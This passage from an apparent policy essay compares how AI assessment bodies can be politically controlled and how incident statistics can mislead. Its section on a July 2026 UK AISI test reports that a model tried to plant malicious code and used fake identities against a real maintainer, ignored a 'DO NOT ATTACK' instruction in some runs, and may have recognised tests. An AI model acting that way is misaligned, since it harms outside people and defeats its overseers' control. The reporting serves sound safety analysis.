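The last item is probably true, because two news organisations reported it from what appear to be different sources, and a White House official defended the idea. No one has produced an example of the White House altering a finding. If officials toned one down, outsiders would have no original to compare it with. They could make that comparison for the Iraq dossier once the Butler committee had printed the intelligence papers.

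The move also changed less in law than AP's description of the centre as "independent" suggests. The centre already answered to the president through Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, and the White House has shortened that chain of command. While the centre was still entirely within his department, Lutnick could rename it and put his own slogan on its findings.

### Four ways of dividing control

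Other bodies that assess AI or similarly disputed risks give politicians less power over the text, or give it to many governments at once. The table shows who can interfere with a finding in each arrangement:

| Body | Who can delay it | Who can edit it | Who can keep it from the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department and the White House | The same | The same, and the NSA's director for classified cyber assessments |
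| UK AI Security Institute | Its department | The institute and its department | Its department, or a company that refuses access beforehand |
| US Government Accountability Office | The members of Congress who asked for the report, for up to 30 days | Its own staff | Officials who classify the information |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers | Its chair and writers | No single government |
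| Climate panel's summary | Any government that holds out | Governments, with the authors' agreement | A determined government, but only from the summary |

### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute's formal position is not much stronger than CAISI's. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it too has a minister above it. The British government set it up in 2023 without passing a law to protect it, and it relied on companies voluntarily letting it test their unreleased models.

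In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute published test results for five widely used models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers couldn't tell which companies had made them. Anonymity allowed the institute to release bad news without singling out a developer. It also meant that customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer model, and journalists couldn't ask a particular company to explain its results.

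The institute has since become more open. It named Kimi K3 in its joint assessment with CAISI, and in October 2026 it published an investigation of an incident in its own testing and named the Anthropic model involved. An institute that reports problems in its own work is less likely to be hiding problems in the work of others. Britain's new standards on the public use of research also put some pressure on ministers who quote unpublished tests.

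None of this would stop a determined government. The institute is open by habit, as CAISI's predecessor was in 2024. Its larger budget helps it test more models but doesn't affect who approves its press releases. A publication deadline set by law would better protect that openness.

### An auditor that works for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal programmes on behalf of Congress. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, usually from a list drawn up by a congressional commission, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The term is fifteen years, longer than any president can serve. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general early, so a president who dislikes a GAO report can't replace the person responsible for it.

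GAO normally sends a draft report to the agency it examined and prints the agency's written comments in the final version. The agency can point out mistakes or dispute the conclusions, but it can't delete findings. Readers therefore see the finding and the objection together, which Bennet's half-page dissent to the Immigration Commission did not let them do.

GAO also has long experience of covert testing. In 2014 its investigators applied by telephone and online for subsidised health insurance under twelve invented identities, and eleven of the applications succeeded. In 2026 it covertly tested chatbots. The method suits AI because a company that doesn't know who is asking can't give the testers a specially prepared version or more cautious settings. A major limitation is that undercover testers can use only what the public can use, so GAO would find a dangerous product after its release,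 whereas CAISI might find it before.

Selection can still happen when Congress chooses the question. Much of GAO's work comes from requests by committee leaders, who have political commitments. A chair who wants to embarrass an administration can ask about its worst programme and ignore the others. The insurance test was popular with opponents of the health law for this reason. But leaders of the minority party can also request reports, so the two parties' interests partly balance each other, which can't happen within a single government department.

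### Independent authors and the governments behind them

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit of governments in November 2023. It appointed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and he leads a team of independent writers. Countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February.

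The panel's members comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what to change or delete. A government that objects to a passage can therefore only send the writers a correction or a complaint and, if that doesn't persuade them, decline to support the report.

Britain has more influence over the report than the other countries, because it chose the chair and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. It exerts this influence mostly at the first stage, the choice of investigators. Bengio had already warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI when Britain appointed him, so someone sceptical of those risks could reasonably object. The objection is weaker because the first full edition, published in January 2025, included the sceptics' view. It reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, others thought it likely, and a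 third group thought it moderately likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

That way of showing disagreement reveals that a dispute exists, but not how many experts are on each side or who they are. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme was more useful because readers knew which agency disagreed and on what grounds, so they could judge its expertise. The AI report could likewise include short dissents from named panel members beside the passages they dispute.

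About thirty countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States, which had backed the previous edition, did not, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Their refusal didn't remove anything from the report, which is the main strength of the arrangement, but it left them free to ignore the report without contradicting anything they had signed.

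### Line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments much more. Scientists write a full assessment, often more than a thousand pages long, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet the scientists and must agree by consensus on every line of the summary. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full assessment, which the governments accept as a whole but don't rewrite.

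Approving the text gives governments joint ownership of it. A minister whose delegation approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. The sentence has also withstood objections from governments ranging from oil exporters to small island states.

Negotiating an assessment with governments can weaken its wording. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, delegates argued at length about how to describe humanity's effect on the climate. The scientists' draft had called it "appreciable". The agreed sentence said that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", which means only that the influence can be detected. The more cautious wording was probably worth accepting, because the governments had agreed for the first time that people were changing the climate.

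Delegates cut more from the 2014 summary on reducing emissions. They removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because the groupings could affect who had to pay for reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. They had taken out whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The deleted material remained in the longer documents, but far fewer people read those. A summary can mislead even when the full evidence is published, as the Immigration Commission's did.

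One government's approval doesn't guarantee the support of later ones either. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, whose summaries American delegates had approved for more than thirty years.

For AI, the slowness of the process would be a bigger problem than its caution. The IPCC's last full round of assessments took about eight years. CAISI and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 in a week. A summary that governments negotiated for even six months would describe models that many users had already abandoned. Governments could also easily delay an unwelcome sentence about their own companies, since every sentence would need their consent.

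As a compromise, the AI report's writers could keep publishing their own summary on a fixed date, and governments could negotiate a much shorter statement afterwards. Readers could then compare the two. If the writers reported that current safeguards often fail and the governments stated only that safeguards could improve, the difference would be evidence of what the governments didn't want to admit. Some of this comparison is already possible for IPCC reports, because the IPCC publishes drafts and reviewers' comments once a report is complete, and independent reporters at its meetings often record which country objected to which line.

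## AI incident reports and how they are counted

Even if governments and companies publish every incident report they receive, readers may still not know whether AI is becoming safer. The number of incidents depends on how much people use a system, and the number of reports also depends on how often people notice incidents and report them. People on either side of an argument can therefore choose the figure that supports their position.

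### One set of figures, three conclusions

Suppose people used an AI system 2 million times last year and 9 million times this year:

| | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 90 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reported | 50% | 10% |
| True number of incidents | 80 | 900 |
| True incidents per million uses | 40 | 100 |

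If use of an AI system more than quadruples, reported incidents can more than double even as the reported rate falls from 20 to 10 per million uses. A campaigner can truthfully cite the rise in incidents, and the company can truthfully cite the fall in the rate. But if people reported half of all incidents last year and only a tenth this year, the true rate rose from 40 to 100 per million uses. The share reported might fall because users have got used to the system's mistakes, or because the company made its complaint form harder to find.

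In this example, the true rate has fallen only if the share of incidents that people reported this year is more than half of last year's share. So a reader who thinks that people reported 50% of incidents last year needs to believe that they reported more than 25% this year before accepting the company's claim.

A company that keeps records can estimate the reporting share by checking a random sample. If reviewers read 90,000 of this year's 9 million uses and find 9 incidents, the true rate is about 100 per million. With so few incidents, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 190 per million, but even 46 is more than four times the reported rate. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers fail to recognise some incidents.

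The denominator of an incident rate should count the occasions when the incident could have happened. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts. With the fourth incident included, its later search of 481 million transcripts gives one per 120 million. The second rate is over two thousand times lower, but the wider search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to go on to a second check, which Claude carried out. The wider search was meant to find missed incidents, so quoting "four in 481 million" as a rate of misbehaviour would misuse it.

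### Waymo's crashes and California's freeway ban

Incident rates are easier to calculate for driverless cars than for most AI systems because companies can count miles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in five areas of the United States. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82% over the first 220 million miles.

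Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures because it wants permission to expand, but outsiders can check many of them. Waymo (2025) offers its data for download, including past versions, and links crashes to the reports it files with the federal road-safety regulator. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it probably makes Waymo look worse than a count of only the cars' own mistakes would. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure, not a software error.

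Crash counts for driverless cars are hard to compare with those for human drivers because the companies have to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers often keep to themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, looked at 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that only 22% of these were serious enough for a human driver to have had to tell the police, so counting all 736 against the cars would have been unfair. The researchers also found 50 such crashes involving Cruise, a rival company, but couldn't tell whether that was a good or terrible record because only Waymo's mileage was available to calculate a crash rate.

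California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 and announced the ban six days later. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The ban will remain until the company fixes the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

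The crash comparison is strong evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where the cars mostly drive, but poor evidence about freeway closures. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) noted that Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 areas. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for ordinary surface streets. If the current version does too, it includes very little freeway driving. Crash data also leave out any car that drives past workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone.

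The DMV's evidence has the opposite weakness. It shows that the cars have a fault that persisted after attempts to fix it, but not how often the fault appears. Measuring that would require counting the closures the cars met. Three cars entering a closure would be alarming if Waymo's fleet had met 300 closures, but much less so if it had met 30,000. A fair assessment would also consider how often human drivers enter closures.

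Waymo's cars can be safer overall, as the company says, and still be dangerous around roadworks, as the DMV says. A regulator doesn't need a rate to act on a repeated fault when the next case could kill a worker. The DMV would need a rate to claim that the ban reduces injuries overall, because some passengers will now ride on freeways with human drivers instead.

### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through a security exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that some of the models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project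 and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed because people spotted the code.

AISI could publish this about its own test without asking Congress or a company's lawyers, and its counts support several different headlines:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
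| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

"Nineteen attacks" is the worst choice, because AISI explained that the actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained effort. "Eight per cent of runs" makes Mythos 5 look better than it was, because it includes runs by models that behaved. The fairest figure for Mythos 5 is nine runs in 43. If the runs were independent, its true rate in this exercise could plausibly lie between 11% and 35%, but they weren't fully independent, because one agent left instructions in public messages that later agents found and used.

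The exercise was also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for ten of Mythos 5's runs mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and the model tried it anyway in seven of them. An impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules, but AISI found that this didn't explain all of the model's behaviour, since it also targeted outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

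In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count as AISI's analysis, nine runs out of 43, and describes the same unusual conditions. Both accounts are more believable because each organisation admitted something awkward for itself. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be, because the two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they went.

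Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Both can be true, because a maintainer who had to deal with fake accounts was affected even though his project was unharmed.

Anthropic and AISI disagree more about why Anthropic's newer models do better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated security challenges built by AISI's researchers, each starting after several failed attempts at a solution. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all later models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI's team couldn't rule out that the newer models did better because they recognised the test, since they raised that possibility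 much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Saying that Anthropic cut attacks from 60% to zero would therefore be accurate for these tests but could mislead readers about the models themselves.

The same research includes a result that critics of AI companies could easily misuse. In simulated reruns of the July incident, the researchers gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that its target was a real person. It kept attacking, even though it often said, when asked separately, that the attack would do real harm. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes, it kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs. A critic could report only that the model attacked after an explicit order not to, and a defender could report only that it stopped in 88% of runs.

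AISI's August report was careful, but a reader who wanted ammunition could find it there:

| Words from UK AISI's report | Who might quote them | What the quotation leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the behaviour was possible, sustained, and new" | Supporters of regulation | AISI couldn't say how likely it was in other conditions |
| "It was never instructed to deceive" | Supporters of regulation | Nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people either |
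| "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" | Opponents of regulation | The sentence begins "To some degree" |
| "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm" | Opponents of regulation | AISI thought the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first response, which was that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. The point is reasonable, and it moves attention from the model to the test.

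Press coverage both overstated and understated the incident. Tech Times UK's headline, *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), conflates the real incident with the simulated reruns, so a reader could easily think that somebody had warned the model in July. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* concluded that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own", although nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. It did quote AISI's warning at length.

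### Would any reporting system have caught it?

Three laws and two public databases now collect reports of AI incidents, and each is likely to miss different things:

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | What is public | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, and members of the public | Catastrophic harm, injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, or dangerous deception of the developer | A yearly anonymised summary | Leaves out most near misses |
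| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Broadly similar events | A yearly report by a state office | The same, and a short deadline favours guesses about the cause |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general models | Death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, the environment or basic rights | No duty to publish each report | Leaves out harm that nobody traces to AI |
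| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors checking | Alleged harm or near harm | Nearly everything | Follows what journalists cover |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, as software collects news articles | News of a harm or a hazard | Its summaries and the links | Grows when the press takes more interest in AI |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The July incident probably would not have qualified, because Mythos 5 injured nobody and tried to deceive a stranger, while the law covers models that deceive their own developer. The EU's list wouldn't clearly cover it either, because no serious harm followed. An editor of the AI Incident Database could accept it as a near harm, but only because AISI chose to publish it.

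These laws therefore record disasters better than warning signs. A company can also truthfully report "no critical safety incidents" in a year when its models unsuccessfully attacked several strangers. A stricter definition of an incident lowers the total, as does a drop in the share of incidents reported, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which happened.

If newspapers double their coverage of AI, the number of incidents recorded in the databases can double without any change in AI. Famous chatbots will appear more often than obscure software that decides insurance claims, and English-speaking countries more often than others. People quote the databases mostly for trends, which they are bad at showing, though they are good for finding examples of what can go wrong.

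There is little to judge the laws by so far, because California's first summary isn't due until 2027 and New York's duties start in January of that year. The most informative incident reports of 2026 came from organisations that chose to publish them, which is itself a kind of selection. As a result, AISI and Anthropic look worse than a developer that didn't search for incidents or disclose any.

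### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

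Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, may not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the mistake wasn't deliberate. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

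A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It can recommend changes to the FAA but can't make rules, so it is free to conclude that the FAA's rules contributed to a crash. Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports, including its findings on cause, in lawsuits for damages. A victim's lawyer can still use the investigators' factual reports but has to prove the cause independently. This makes airlines less afraid that helping an investigator will lose them a lawsuit. The Board's independence has limits, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members before that member's term ended.

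Several parts of this design would suit AI. Engineers and outside testers could report near misses to a body that doesn't regulate their company. A rule like the NTSB's would also ease the fear of lawsuits that, according to Casper and colleagues, discourages AI companies from investigating risks closely. The July incident shows why the investigator should be separate. AISI designed and ran the test, then explained what had gone wrong, and Anthropic had made the model. AISI recognized this problem and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

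Other parts of aviation reporting would be harder to copy. A pilot usually knows that something went wrong, but an AI company may have millions of transcripts that no person has read. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced models and a few technical details would identify the company involved. Protection for people who report would work better if it covered the engineer and not the firm, because a company could otherwise file a report to escape a penalty for a risk it had knowingly taken. Courts would also need access to the logs, since a victim can't independently prove the cause if the developer holds all the evidence.

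### The fields an incident report needs

Most of what a fair reader needs to know about the July incident is already in AISI's reports, but it is spread over many pages and three months. A short form at the top would keep it together:

| Field | Entry for the July 2026 incident |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | Models acted against people outside the test, and one tried to plant malicious code in a public project |
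| Actual harm | None found, though GitHub, the site that hosted the project, had to help remove what the models had left behind |
| Possible harm | Serious. Human reviewers stopped the worst attempt |
| Count and unit | 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Denominator | 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How thoroughly anyone looked | Software and experts reviewed all 122 runs |
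| Conditions | Internet on, cyber filters off, some faulty instructions |
| Comparison | Seven models in the same exercise, with no rate for ordinary use |
| Who wrote the report | AISI, which also ran the test |
| Still unknown | When the model understood that its targets were real |
| Disagreement | Added in October: do newer models behave better, or recognise tests? |
| Outside review | METR |

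For incidents in ordinary use, the form would also need an estimate of the share that gets reported and how the company arrived at it. A company that has no estimate should write "unknown". Each entry should be dated, and the publisher should keep old versions, as Waymo does with its crash data, so that nobody can redefine an incident without anyone noticing when the numbers get worse.

People will quote a single line from an incident report, so the author should write one that is hard to misuse, with the count, denominator, conditions and harm close together. For July, it could be "In 9 of 43 test runs with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 took actions against real people or organisations, and investigators found no resulting harm." A campaigner who stopped quoting at "organisations" would still include the rate and the conditions. A company that quoted only "investigators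 found no resulting harm" would have to cut the sentence in half, and anyone could look up the part it left out.
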